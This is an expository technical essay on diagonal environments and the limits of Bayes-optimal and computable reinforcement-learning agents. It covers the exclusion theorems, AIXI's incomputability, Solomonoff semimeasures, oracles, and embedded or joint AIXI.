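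The environment's total computation over a run depends on how it stores π. If it starts the greedy learner afresh at every step, it rereads the entire record each time, for a total of 499,500 past presses over the first 1,000 steps. If it keeps a copy of the learner with running totals, as in the practical version of one environment that Alexander and colleagues describe, it makes one small update per step.

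An environment can also defeat π with less information than μ_π contains. It only needs the list of actions that π takes if every reward is 0, and it can reward the opposite action at each step, regardless of the history. This is Legg's inverting sequence with rewards added. The greedy learner's list is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, so it never earns a reward from a box that rewards button 1 at odd steps and button 0 at even steps. This alternating box differs from μ_π. If an agent presses 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 in μ_π, the stored program chooses 0 at the sixth step and the environment rewards button 1, whereas the alternating box would reward button 0. But the greedy learner never produces that history, and it gets no reward in either environment. For a more sophisticated policy, the list of actions may follow no simple pattern, and the environment would then have to run the policy to find them.

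### Whether the problem is fair

Philosophers who compare theories of rational choice have met almost the same construction, and some object to it. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defends a theory of choice partly on the ground that people who follow it end up better off than people who follow its two main rivals, causal and evidential decision theory. Because anyone can invent a game that rewards people for following one theory and penalizes them for following another, Yudkowsky and Soares restrict the comparison to what they call fair problems. In these problems, the agent's beliefs are accurate, and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand.

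In a footnote they consider Fiona, who follows their theory, and a person who has a copy of her and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses, while followers of the rival theories might win. They regard this as intuitively unfair to Fiona. If her program had recommended the other action, the copy would have taken it too, and she would still have lost. The same complaint against μ_π would be that it punishes π for which program it is, since π would have earned nothing whatever it chose.

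This objection wrongly assumes that the environment μ_π would change along with the program. If a programmer edits the greedy learner to break the first tie towards button 1 and puts it back into the old environment, it earns a reward at the first step.

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues that such problems are fair. A player must take one of two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 or an opaque one. The opaque box is empty if a certain decision theory, XDT, permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000. If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who takes the other box gets $2,000. If XDT recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing and anyone who takes the other box gets $1,000. Followers of XDT get $1,000 less in both cases. The organiser only has to work out what XDT recommends,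 and can fill the boxes without knowing who will play or what theory the player follows. Every player faces the same boxes with the same contents, one choice is better, and the payment depends only on the choice.

All of this is also true of μ_π. A program that alternates, starting with 0, has code unlike the greedy learner's, but it makes the same presses in the learner's diagonal environment and also earns nothing. An environment that punished the program itself could treat the two differently. Alexander and colleagues construct an extended environment in which two agents act identically in every situation they can reach, but one earns 1 and the other 0. The environment checks what each agent would do after an action that neither ever takes. μ_π can't make that distinction, because its rewards depend only on the history and the action.

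Skalse also considers replies to this conclusion. One is that players who know which theory they follow can predict their own choices, so a follower of XDT and a follower of a rival theory hold different beliefs when they choose, and perhaps don't face the same problem. Skalse finds this plausible, but notes that it would also disqualify some versions of Newcomb's problem, a standard test case in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the player's choice. The reply is weaker against μ_π, because the greedy learner and the alternating program have no beliefs about their own future presses and so do not differ in that respect. Another reply is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would otherwise get nothing. π has no such second-best choice, because a diagonal environment built from π gives it a reward of 0 whatever it does.

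Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result in "act differently from Fiona" with her rival Carl's result in "act differently from Carl", though they admit that they know of no general way to match problems like this. Diagonal environments are easy to match, since each policy can be placed in the environment built from its own program. But every deterministic policy then scores 0, just as it does in the environment that examines each agent that enters, so the comparison cannot rank these policies.

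Fairness matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's question of how to rank decision theories. It matters less for a claim that some agent does well in every computable environment, because μ_π is one of those environments whether or not it is fair. Lattimore and Hutter chose the class of computable environments because, if the universe is computable, the class contains everything an agent could meet. Excluding diagonal environments as contrived would require a different list for each agent, since μ_π is hopeless for π but easy for many other policies. Even with those exclusions, the greedy learner would still earn nothing from the alternating box, which contains no copy of any agent's program.

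## Why a Bayes-optimal agent cannot have this environment among its hypotheses

A Bayesian agent cannot learn to get reward in its own diagonal environment, μ_π, because the environment contains the agent's whole program, including the part that weighs evidence. Suppose the agent gives μ_π a small prior probability and switches buttons after 50 zero rewards, which fit μ_π perfectly. The environment's copy of the program switches after 50 zeros too, so the agent still gets no reward. An agent that never escapes from μ_π must therefore either disregard strong evidence for it, which a Bayes-optimal agent does not do, or have given it no prior probability.

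### The theorem and its proof

Let M be a countable class of environments, each with a positive prior weight, and let ξ be their mixture. Each environment is a proper probability measure, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts always add up to 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum, as in geometric discounting. If a deterministic policy π is optimal for ξ, then μ_π is not in M.

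This theorem is derived from published results rather than quoted from one of them. The most similar proof is Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is not computable, which takes almost the same steps. Their environment gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first departs from π, whereas μ_π gives a reward only at the steps where the agent departs from π.

Suppose that μ_π is in M with prior weight w > 0, and let π act in it. Then every reward is 0.

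1. The posterior weight of μ_π never falls below w. After t zeros it equals w/ξ(t zeros), where ξ(t zeros) is the probability that the mixture gave to those zeros under π's actions. The numerator is just w because μ_π predicted every zero with certainty, and the denominator is at most 1.
2. The opposite policy always has a value of at least w under ξ. A policy's value under a mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, weighted by their posterior weights. The opposite policy has value 1 in μ_π and at least 0 everywhere else.
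3. The value of π under ξ tends to π's true value, which is 0.
4. Since π is optimal for ξ, its value under ξ is at least as high as the opposite policy's, so it never falls below w. This contradicts step 3, so w cannot be positive.

Step 3 is an instance of on-policy value convergence, which Marcus Hutter proved in a 2005 book (Theorem 5.36). For any environment in M and any policy, the mixture's estimate of the policy's value approaches the true value along the history that the policy produces. Hutter proved convergence on average over possible histories, and Leike strengthened this to convergence with probability 1. Leike's proof starts from Blackwell and Dubins's result that forecasts converge. If two forecasts differ by at most δ in the probability of every future event, the values they imply also differ by at most δ, because a value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1.

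There is a shorter proof for μ_π. As t grows, ξ(t zeros) never increases and never falls below w, so it approaches a limit L ≥ w. This limit is the mixture's initial probability that π never earns a reward. After t zeros, the mixture's probability that π will ever earn a reward is 1 − L/ξ(t zeros), which tends to 0. The value of π cannot exceed this probability, so it also tends to 0.

None of these steps requires π to be computable, but computability determines how serious the exclusion is. If π is computable, so is μ_π, and the agent's hypothesis class leaves out at least one computable environment.

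### How the evidence drives an optimal agent away from π

Suppose an agent has only two hypotheses: μ_π, with weight 0.1, and a "loyal" environment, with weight 0.9, that gives a reward with probability 1/2, but only when the agent takes the action π would take. At first, π has a much higher value under this mixture than the opposite policy. The table shows how both values change if the agent follows π and receives only zeros.

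| Zeros so far | Weight of μ_π | Value of π | Value of the opposite policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

An optimal agent tries the other button after at most three zeros. If μ_π is the true environment, that press earns a reward, which is impossible in the loyal environment, and the agent earns a reward at every step from then on. So the agent does well in μ_π, but its policy is no longer π.

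The new policy also has a diagonal environment, which is not among the two hypotheses. In that environment, the agent gets no reward when it tests the other button. It concludes that it is in the loyal environment and returns to π's presses forever, expecting a reward half the time but never receiving one. Adding this environment to the class would change the optimal policy again, and a different environment would then defeat it.

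### Agents that are only nearly optimal

Suppose that π is merely ε-optimal for ξ. After t zeros in μ_π, the opposite policy is worth at least the current posterior weight of μ_π, so π must be worth more than that weight minus ε. Since π's value tends to 0, the posterior weight of μ_π must stay at or below ε in the limit. That limit is w/L, so the condition amounts to

w ≤ ε · L

The diagonal environment may account for at most a fraction ε of the probability that the agent originally gave to earning nothing for ever.

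The policy "always press 0" has a simple diagonal environment, in which pressing 1 always gives a reward of 1 and pressing 0 never gives any. Suppose an agent gives this environment a weight of 0.001 and gives the remaining 0.999 to an environment that never gives a reward. Its expected reward is then 0 for pressing 0 and 0.001 for pressing 1. If the agent is allowed to fall short of the optimum by ε = 0.01, it can press 0 for ever, and the weights never change because pressing 0 gives no reward under either hypothesis. If button 1 does give rewards, the agent misses one at every step, although it expects to lose only 0.001. An exact optimiser with the same beliefs would press 1, because that has the higher expected reward.

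The argument so far assumes only that π is nearly optimal on the histories it produces itself. The usual definition, which Leike also adopts, covers every history. "Always press 0" does not meet this definition, because it would keep pressing 0 even if somebody else had pressed 1 and received a reward. The policy "press 0 until a reward arrives, then press 1" does meet it, but it has a different diagonal environment, which switches to rewarding button 0 after the first reward and is not in the class.

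With geometric discounting, for any ε below 1, a policy can be ε-optimal after every history only if the mixture gives its diagonal environment zero weight. This also follows from the convergence of forecasts. Suppose the class contains μ_π, and someone chooses every press by tossing a coin. The mixture's forecasts for the coin-tosser converge to the truth. Over the next m steps, the coin-tosser has a 2^(−m) chance of pressing exactly as π would, and the same chance of pressing as the opposite policy would, so the forecasts for both policies must become accurate too. After a long enough record, the mixture predicts almost no reward for π over those m steps and almost full reward for the opposite policy. For large m the difference in value is close to 1, so π is far from optimal after that record.

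The result for nearly optimal agents matters because an exactly optimal policy can be uncomputable even when the mixture is computable. For example, an environment could show the agent a number n and then let it press one of two buttons once. The environment runs program n on input n. If the program halts after s steps and prints the name of a button, pressing the other button gives a reward with probability 1/2 + 2^(−s−1). Every other press gives a reward with probability 1/2. A program can compute these probabilities to any precision, because a program that has already run for a long time can add only a tiny amount to them if it halts later.

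Suppose some program p could always find a best button from n. When the environment shows the number p, it runs p on p, and p prints the button it would choose. The other button is then better, so no such program exists. The difficulty is that the buttons are equally good if program n never halts, and no program can always recognise this. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 can avoid the problem by running program n for five steps and ignoring any later halt, which would change the probabilities by less than 0.01.

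More generally, Leike and Hutter prove that if an environment is a computable probability measure and the discounting is computable, some exactly optimal policy is limit computable, and for every ε some ε-optimal policy is computable. To find a nearly optimal action, a program looks ahead until the remaining rewards carry too little weight to matter, estimates the best value available after each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A computable mixture is itself such an environment, so it has a computable ε-optimal policy. The diagonal environment for that policy is also computable, and by the coin-tossing argument the mixture does not contain it. So no computable mixture contains every computable environment, even if the agent may ignore small differences between actions.

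### What the excluded agent believes

The greedy learner makes the same estimates as a Bayesian who assumes that each button has a fixed chance of giving a reward and initially considers all values of that chance equally likely. The diagonal environment is not among this learner's hypotheses, because a button's chance of giving a reward in that environment depends on the history.

After 1,000 steps in its diagonal environment, the learner has pressed each button 500 times without a reward. It estimates each button's chance of giving a reward at 1/502, and for either button it is more than 99% certain that the chance is below 1/100. It has in effect concluded that neither button gives rewards, although at every step the button it did not press would have given one.

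The learner predicts its own rewards very well. Its total log loss over the 1,000 steps is about 18 bits, nearly all of it from the early steps, and its expected reward converges to the true value of 0. The agent with the loyal hypothesis keeps expecting a reward half the time because it has no other surviving hypothesis, even though this one assigns a probability of about one in a million to the first 20 zeros on π's presses.

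### Failures when the true environment is in the class

The steps of the exclusion proof also show what a Bayes-optimal agent gains from having the true environment μ in its class. Write V*(μ, h) for the best value still available in μ after history h. In the long run, apart from an error that tends to 0,

V(π, μ, h) ≥ w(μ | h) · V*(μ, h)

The agent's true value approaches the value it expects. It expects at least as much as it would from the policy that is best in μ, and that is at least w(μ | h) · V*(μ, h). A diagonal environment would break this bound, because the agent's true value there is 0 and the bound is at least w. But the bound is weak when the true environment's posterior weight stays small. In the first section's example, an agent pressed L forever and earned 0.5 when 0.75 was available. The true environment kept a weight of 0.1, so the bound guaranteed only 0.075.

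*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly a prior can mislead an agent in this way. The construction works for any computable policy π and any universal mixture, such as the one AIXI uses. It adds a harsh copy of the mixture, which makes the same predictions as the original as long as the agent follows π but gives reward 0 for ever after the first departure. The harsh copy and the original receive weights in the ratio 1 to ε. With ε = 0.1, the copy has about 0.91 of the total weight, so departing from π is worth at most about 0.09. If the expected reward from π under the original mixture is more than 0.1, following π is the only optimal choice. Experience cannot change these weights while the agent follows π, because the copy and the original make the same predictions.

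Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy and any margin, there is a dogmatic prior under which AIXI's value from the start is within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. This holds even for a policy of doing nothing.

The environment μ_π is computable and so belongs to the class. Even a dogmatic prior cannot keep the agent following π forever in this environment. As the zeros accumulate, the agent's expected value from following π falls towards 0. Eventually the agent expects more from the small chance that a different press will be rewarded, so it departs from π. The reward it then receives rules out the harsh copy. A dogmatic prior works best for a policy that yields a modest but steady reward.

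A related failure affects every prior. In 2010, Laurent Orseau refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would eventually do well on average in every computable environment. In Leike's version of the proof, one button gives a reward of 1/2 and the other begins a run of zero rewards long enough to use up nearly all of the agent's discounted future. If the agent explored the second button infinitely often, its true value at those moments would tend to 0, and so would its expected value. But the safe button guarantees an expected value of at least w/2, where w is the prior weight of this environment. The agent must therefore stop exploring after some step t₀. A second computable environment is identical up to t₀, after which the second button gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent never discovers this, so it loses 1/2 per step. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

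Traps, which are situations from which the agent can never recover its lost reward, make the problem worse. The bound above doesn't protect against them, because it only concerns the value still available. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, observe that a Bayes-optimal agent avoids actions it considers likely to lead to traps, so it may never learn enough to correct its prior. Exploring everything doesn't solve the problem either. Leike notes that an agent that is sure to learn the best policy in every environment has to enter every trap, because any of them might hide a large reward.

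More exploration would overcome the "good enough" effect and, if there are no traps, would also reveal that a dogmatic prior is false. It does not help in a diagonal environment if the exploration follows a fixed program. If an agent tries the other button at every hundredth step, the environment's copy of the agent does the same, so the environment still rewards the opposite action.

### Learning to act well in every computable environment

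Lattimore and Hutter ask whether any policy, Bayesian or not, can learn to act well in every deterministic computable environment. They consider weak asymptotic optimality, which allows rare mistakes forever, and a strong version, which requires the gap to the best possible value to shrink to zero itself, not just on average. They prove three negative results for deterministic policies, and only the second uses the diagonal environment.

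| What cannot exist | Discounting | Environment used in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A strongly optimal policy, computable or not | Any computable discounting | A long run of an unattractive action unlocks a high reward |
| A computable, weakly optimal policy | Any computable discounting | The diagonal environment μ_π |
| A weakly optimal policy, computable or not | Weight 1/(k(k + 1)) at step k | An even longer run unlocks a high reward |

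The first proof begins with an environment in which "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down". Lattimore and Hutter then build a second environment that gives the same rewards until a long run of "down" occurs after the policy has stopped making them. From then on, "down" gives a reward of 1 forever. The policy never makes that run, so its value is at least 1/4 below optimal. The second environment depends on the policy only through a single number, the time when the long runs stop, so it does not need to simulate the policy, and the proof also works against incomputable policies.

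The third result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so an adequate test starting at step t must last until about step 2t. Such tests take up too large a share of the agent's life for even its average performance to approach the optimum.

With geometric discounting, the horizon stays fixed, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal with probability 1. The policy works through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one consistent with its history were true. At step n, it has a 1/n probability of starting a burst of about log n random actions. These bursts are rare enough not to affect the average, but they eventually become long enough to expose any error that matters within the horizon. No program can carry out this policy, because no program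 can list all of these environments and nothing else.

Under geometric discounting, weak optimality is possible in principle, but the diagonal environment μ_π rules it out for every deterministic program π. Under the far-sighted discounting of the third result, weak optimality is impossible even for incomputable agents.

Lattimore and Hutter do not consider the second result a serious practical obstacle. They point out that μ_π is a single environment about as complex as the policy itself, and they doubt that the world is generally so adversarial. They make an exception for environments that are learning agents, where they foresee a possible arms race in complexity. They also note that if a program can list the environments in the class, a program with access to random numbers can implement their policy. One such class is the set of all finite-state environments with deterministic transitions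 and rational rewards. By Bārzdiņš's theorem, predictors need such a list too. A deterministic policy still cannot succeed on any class that contains its own diagonal environment.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor have proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that cannot describe their world exactly. In it, a hypothesis can be a set of environments that share some properties and differ in others, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. Such a hypothesis can be true of a diagonal environment without containing the program that the environment runs. For example, an agent that knew only that always pressing 0 in the greedy learner's box gives a reward at every second step could secure that reward, whatever else was true of the box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents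 Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a first implementation for simple problems without changing states. In a test with uncertainty to which the agent could assign no probabilities, its worst-case shortfall from the best policy was smaller than that of standard learners. But the construction of μ_π works against any deterministic program that always halts, whatever form its hypotheses take, so such an infra-Bayesian program still receives no reward in its own diagonal environment.

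## Why AIXI escapes the argument, and at what price

AIXI's hypothesis class contains every lower semicomputable environment, so it contains μ_π for every computable policy π. AIXI can take every computable environment into account only because it is not computable itself. Its class does not contain its own diagonal environment, which rewards only actions AIXI would not take. The exclusion theorem rules this out for every deterministic Bayes-optimal policy, computable or not. AIXI would earn nothing in that environment, but no program can run it, because no program can compute what AIXI would do.

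### The exclusion theorem in reverse

The previous section showed that a given policy's diagonal environment is missing from its hypothesis class. AIXI's class is fixed first, so the theorem restricts its policy instead. If some program computed AIXI's policy π, the diagonal environment μ_π would also be computable and would have a positive weight in AIXI's mixture. But by the theorem its weight is zero, so there is no such program. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI's policy is incomputable for every choice of reference computer, and the result holds however AIXI breaks ties.

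Besides the theorem's conditions on rewards, discounting and the policy, the argument requires every computable deterministic environment to have a positive prior weight, however small. The theorem also assumes that each environment's probabilities for the next percept add up to 1. Some programs in AIXI's class may stop, so their probabilities add up to less than 1, but the short proof still works for them because the missing probability contributes no reward.

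If AIXI's lifetime is fixed, its optimal policy is computable. With exactly 100 steps, for example, it has only finitely many policies, and at least one of them is optimal. A program could store that policy as an enormous table, even though there is no general method for finding the right table. The incomputability result therefore concerns a single procedure that works for every lifetime, or an agent with an endless discounted future.

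Tolerating small errors does not make AIXI computable either. With geometric discounting, the coin-tossing argument of the previous section shows that, for any ε below 1, no computable policy is ε-optimal for AIXI's mixture after every history. That argument relies on the convergence of forecasts, a result that Meulemans and colleagues extend to classes whose members may stop.

### A class that contains its own mixture

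In 1964 Solomonoff noted that the mixture of all computable probability measures is not computable, so it is not in the class it averages. He also proposed other definitions, which Leonid Levin turned into a rigorous theory around 1970. Sterkenburg explains that this theory escapes the diagonal argument the same way a list of computable functions does when it includes programs that sometimes fail to halt.

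A probability measure μ on bit sequences divides the probability of each string x between its two continuations, so that μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). A semimeasure ν only has to satisfy

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x)

and any shortfall is the probability that the sequence stops after x. For example, suppose that a machine prints a 1 and then tosses a coin. On heads, it prints 1s for ever. On tails, it runs some program q and, if q halts, prints 0s for ever. Then ν(1) = 1 and ν(11) = 1/2, while ν(10) is 1/2 if q halts and 0 if it does not. To approximate ν(10) from below, one can answer 0 until q halts and 1/2 from then on. If q never halts, half of the probability disappears after the first bit.

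The lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly those that machines of this kind generate from coin tosses. A program can list all such machines, because it does not have to find out which of them get stuck. The mixture of the whole list is

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ · νᵢ(x)

We can estimate ξ(x) by running the first k machines for k steps, multiplying each estimate of νᵢ(x) by an estimate of its weight, and adding the products. If the weights can also be approximated from below, as Solomonoff's can, the total never falls as k grows, and it converges to ξ(x). So ξ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and it is on the list of semimeasures that it averages. AIXI's mixture has the same property, except that its machines also read the agent's actions and give the probability of a sequence of percepts given those actions.

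Putnam's construction does not refute this. At each step it must find a bit whose probability is at most 1/2, or not much more. Estimates from below can show that a probability exceeds 1/2, but never that it doesn't, because the next estimate might be higher. A sequence that goes against ξ at every step exists, but no program can compute it.

### A second diagonal argument

Prediction requires the ratio ξ(x1)/ξ(x), the probability that the next bit is a 1. This ratio is limit computable (see the first section), but no method can approximate it from below. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, and Sterkenburg later found a simpler proof.

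Suppose that there were such a method. A program could then use it to build a sequence out of blocks of 1s:

1. For every t in parallel, estimate the probability that another 1 follows a record of t 1s. The sequence of endless 1s is computable, so the predictor learns it, and for some t the estimate eventually passes 1/2. Print that many 1s.
2. Print a 0.
3. Repeat the search with the record so far followed by t more 1s, print the block it finds, print another 0, and continue in this way for ever.

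Each search ends, because any finite record followed by endless 1s is a computable sequence. The program therefore prints an infinite computable sequence, and the predictor must converge on it. But the program prints each 0 when the estimated probability of a 1 is above 1/2. The estimates never fall, so the true probability of a 1 is also above 1/2, and the true probability of the 0 is below 1/2. This happens infinitely often, so the predictor does not converge, and the method cannot exist.

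The program only has to confirm that a probability exceeds 1/2, and estimates from below are enough for that. Against Laplace's rule, each block is a single 1. The rule gives another 1 a probability of 2/3 after 1, 3/5 after 101 and 4/7 after 10101, so the program prints a 0 each time. This produces the same alternating sequence that Laplace's rule failed to predict earlier.

Leike and Hutter's original proof relies on a result from an earlier paper. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) shows that there are sequences in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, yet the predictions of Solomonoff's predictor never converge to this rule. If the predictor's next-bit probabilities were lower semicomputable, one could build a hypothesis that uses them for the odd bits and predicts each copy with certainty. This hypothesis would belong to the class that the predictor mixes,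 so the predictor's log loss could exceed the hypothesis's by at most a constant. But on one of these sequences the gap grows without limit, so the next-bit probabilities cannot be lower semicomputable.

The class therefore contains its own mixture only if the definition applies to the probabilities of whole runs. Leike points out that one could instead require each environment's next-percept probabilities to be lower semicomputable. The mixture of those environments would not be lower semicomputable.

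Sterkenburg considers how a forecaster would use such a predictor. Its next-bit probabilities are limit computable, so the forecaster can run the approximation but must eventually stop and announce a number. If a program decides when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor and fails on its own diagonal sequence. If no program decides, the forecaster is relying on something that no computer can do. If computability is not required at all, the plain mixture of computable measures would do just as well, and its probabilities at least add up to 1.

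### Why an oracle only moves the problem up a level

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given ordinary program halts. A machine with this device could compute everything limit computable, including the next-bit probabilities of Solomonoff's predictor. Giving the predictor an oracle may therefore seem to remove the problem.

The diagonal argument applies again once the environment can use the oracle too. A second machine with the same oracle can compute the predictor's probabilities and print the less likely bit each time. The resulting sequence is not in the original class, but one can widen the class to everything that machines with a halting oracle can approximate from below. This wider class also contains its own mixture. However, the block construction still works with oracle machines in place of ordinary ones, so the new mixture's next-bit probabilities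 are not computable with the halting oracle. Computing them takes a stronger oracle that decides which machines with halting oracles halt. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) notes that the obstruction remains for any deterministic oracle.

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers a weaker oracle, which must be right about programs that output 0 or 1 but can give either answer about a program that never halts. Even this oracle can't always be right about machines that consult it, because a machine can query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite, which makes either fixed answer wrong. Reflective AIXI, described in a later section, avoids the contradiction by using an oracle that can answer at random.

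### How far AIXI is from being computable

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies problems by how incomputable they are. "Program q halts" means that there is a step at which q stops, which one can confirm by running q until it does. "Program q halts on every input" means that for every input there is such a step, and no amount of running q can confirm that. Each further alternation between "for every" and "there is" can make a problem harder. The levels correspond to increasingly strong oracles. A machine with a halting oracle can compute exactly the limit-computable functions, the next level requires the stronger oracle just described, and so on.

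Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise ordinary computers cannot approximate it and it is no use as a guide to research. The table gives their upper bounds for agents with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never stops | Limit computable | Computable |
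| AIXI with the recursive value function | One level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI with the iterative value function | Two levels above limit computable | One level above limit computable |

Exact optimality requires an extra level because of ties. Suppose that L and R are both worth exactly 0.5. The estimates for R stay at 0.5, while those for L converge to 0.5 from both sides (0.6, 0.4, 0.51, 0.49 and so on). A program that always picks the action with the higher current estimate would switch between L and R for ever, even though either would be fine. A program that switches only when the other action's estimate is higher by some small margin will stop switching once the estimates are close to their limits, and the action it ends up with is at most slightly worse than the best. The tolerance ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

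The two versions of AIXI in the table differ in how they treat environments that may stop. Hutter's 2005 definition for an infinite future, which Leike and Hutter call iterative, counts rewards only in histories that continue for ever. The recursive definition counts every reward the agent receives, even if the environment stops afterwards. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a small reward, such as 0.01, and the environment continues for ever without another reward. The recursive version chooses the first action, but the iterative version chooses the second because it assigns no value to rewards in a history that ends. The two definitions agree in environments that never stop, but the choice between them matters for AIXI because its mixture includes programs that do stop.

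The choice between the recursive and iterative definitions also matters for computability. Under the recursive definition, if rewards are never negative, looking further ahead or running the environments for longer can never lower the total reward. The total, before dividing by the probability of the history so far, is therefore lower semicomputable, and the value is limit computable. Under the iterative definition, looking further ahead can also remove a reward if the history that contained it turns out to end. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds conditions under which value functions are themselves lower semicomputable, but notes that this does not directly improve the result for AIXI, which needs only limit computability.

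Solomonoff's prior behaves similarly. Removing every program that prints only finitely many bits makes the next-bit probabilities add up to 1, but for some reference computers the predictions are then no longer limit computable, because no finite computation can confirm that a program will print for ever. Solomonoff's normalisation instead divides each next-bit probability by their sum, and its results are still limit computable.

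Leike and Hutter also prove lower bounds, some of which hold only for specially designed reference computers. One such computer gives a large weight to an environment that can show the agent a signal standing for a number n. After the signal, pressing L gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Pressing R gives a reward of 1 at every step if program n halts, and otherwise the environment ends. Suppose this environment has a posterior weight of 0.8 when the signal appears. If program n halts, R is better by at least 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, even if the rest of the mixture makes L better by as much as possible. If program n does not halt, L is better by at least 0.2. An agent that is optimal to within 0.1 must therefore press R exactly when program n halts, so its choices solve the halting problem.

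For the iterative version, a similar construction produces problems that are not even limit computable, so on some reference computers no ordinary program can approximate even an ε-optimal iterative AIXI. For the exact recursive version, the lower bound is only that it must solve the halting problem on some reference computers, which leaves open whether it needs the full extra level in the table.

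In their paper on knowledge-seeking, Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. Most of the time it follows a nearly optimal policy for AIXI's mixture, but it explores whenever it expects to learn enough about the environment. The result requires that the agent's horizon not grow too fast, a condition that geometric discounting satisfies. Limit computability is therefore enough for this kind of optimality, which the diagonal environment rules out for any deterministic computable agent.

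### When the world contains another AIXI

A chess program or any other computable opponent is part of a computable environment, so AIXI's class includes that environment. Marcus Hutter pointed out in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that a second AIXI falls outside the class, because AIXI is not computable. For most classes, and perhaps for all, the Bayes-optimal agent for a class seems to fall outside that class. Hutter asked whether AIXI agents would converge to optimal play against each other, and he considered this the most important fundamental problem in game theory and multi-agent systems.

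Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers. This is harmless as long as the agent and its world are separate. But if the world contains another AIXI, the true environment may not be lower semicomputable, and it may then have no weight in the agent's prior. In that case, every guarantee that assumes the true environment has positive weight no longer holds, including the convergence of forecasts and the convergence of expected to actual value. *Embedded Agency* makes the related objection that AIXI defines rationality only for an agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about.

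AIXI may still perform well when it loses a guarantee. Suppose two AIXI agents each receive a reward whenever they press the same button, and both happen to press 0 from some point on. Each one's record of the other's presses is then a computable sequence. The class contains a simple environment that produces this record, so each agent will learn to predict the other's presses. It may still be wrong about what the other would do after a different press. Its predictions of the other's actual presses may fail only if those presses follow no lower semicomputable rule. The known theorems do not establish how often that would happen between two AIXI agents, or how much reward they would lose.

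### Joint AIXI

Ordinary AIXI has hypotheses about its percepts but none about its own actions. The most direct way to make the agent part of its world is to treat both as the output of a single program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and it predicts the next percept from the history and the latest action:

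probability of e = ξ(h a e) / ξ(h a)

It then chooses the actions that maximise value according to these predictions.

In joint AIXI, the agent's actions change the weights of its hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis gave a press of R a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.3. When the agent presses R, the odds of the first against the second triple before any reward arrives. In ordinary AIXI, the weights change only when the percept arrives. Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI's approach as a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world.

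Joint AIXI's actions come from an optimal policy, not from its mixture, and that policy may be harder to compute than any hypothesis in the class. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about these actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

The test environment is very simple. Pressing 1 gives a reward of 1, and pressing 0 gives a reward of 0. Every even-numbered bit in the record therefore copies the one before it, so the result from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* applies. For some sequence of presses, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct rewards tends to zero as the run gets longer, so its log loss grows without limit. In ordinary AIXI's mixture, the same probability never falls below the prior weight of this environment. The sequence of presses cannot be computable, because then the whole record would be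 too, and Solomonoff's predictor would learn it.

Normalising the mixture repairs the failure. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised mixture's probability for the actual percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops, whatever the actions are. The original mixture therefore loses probability to the record ending, not to the wrong reward. For example, it might give 0.6 to the correct reward, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to the end of the record. Normalisation then raises the correct reward's probability to 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998.

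The positive result covers only deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter thought it unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, though they left the question open. Kusum has since proved a version that allows for chance, but its predictor has a reflective oracle. The negative result is also limited, because the adversary's presses may be ones joint AIXI would never make. Nobody has shown whether joint AIXI, choosing its own actions, learns to behave well in ordinary environments.

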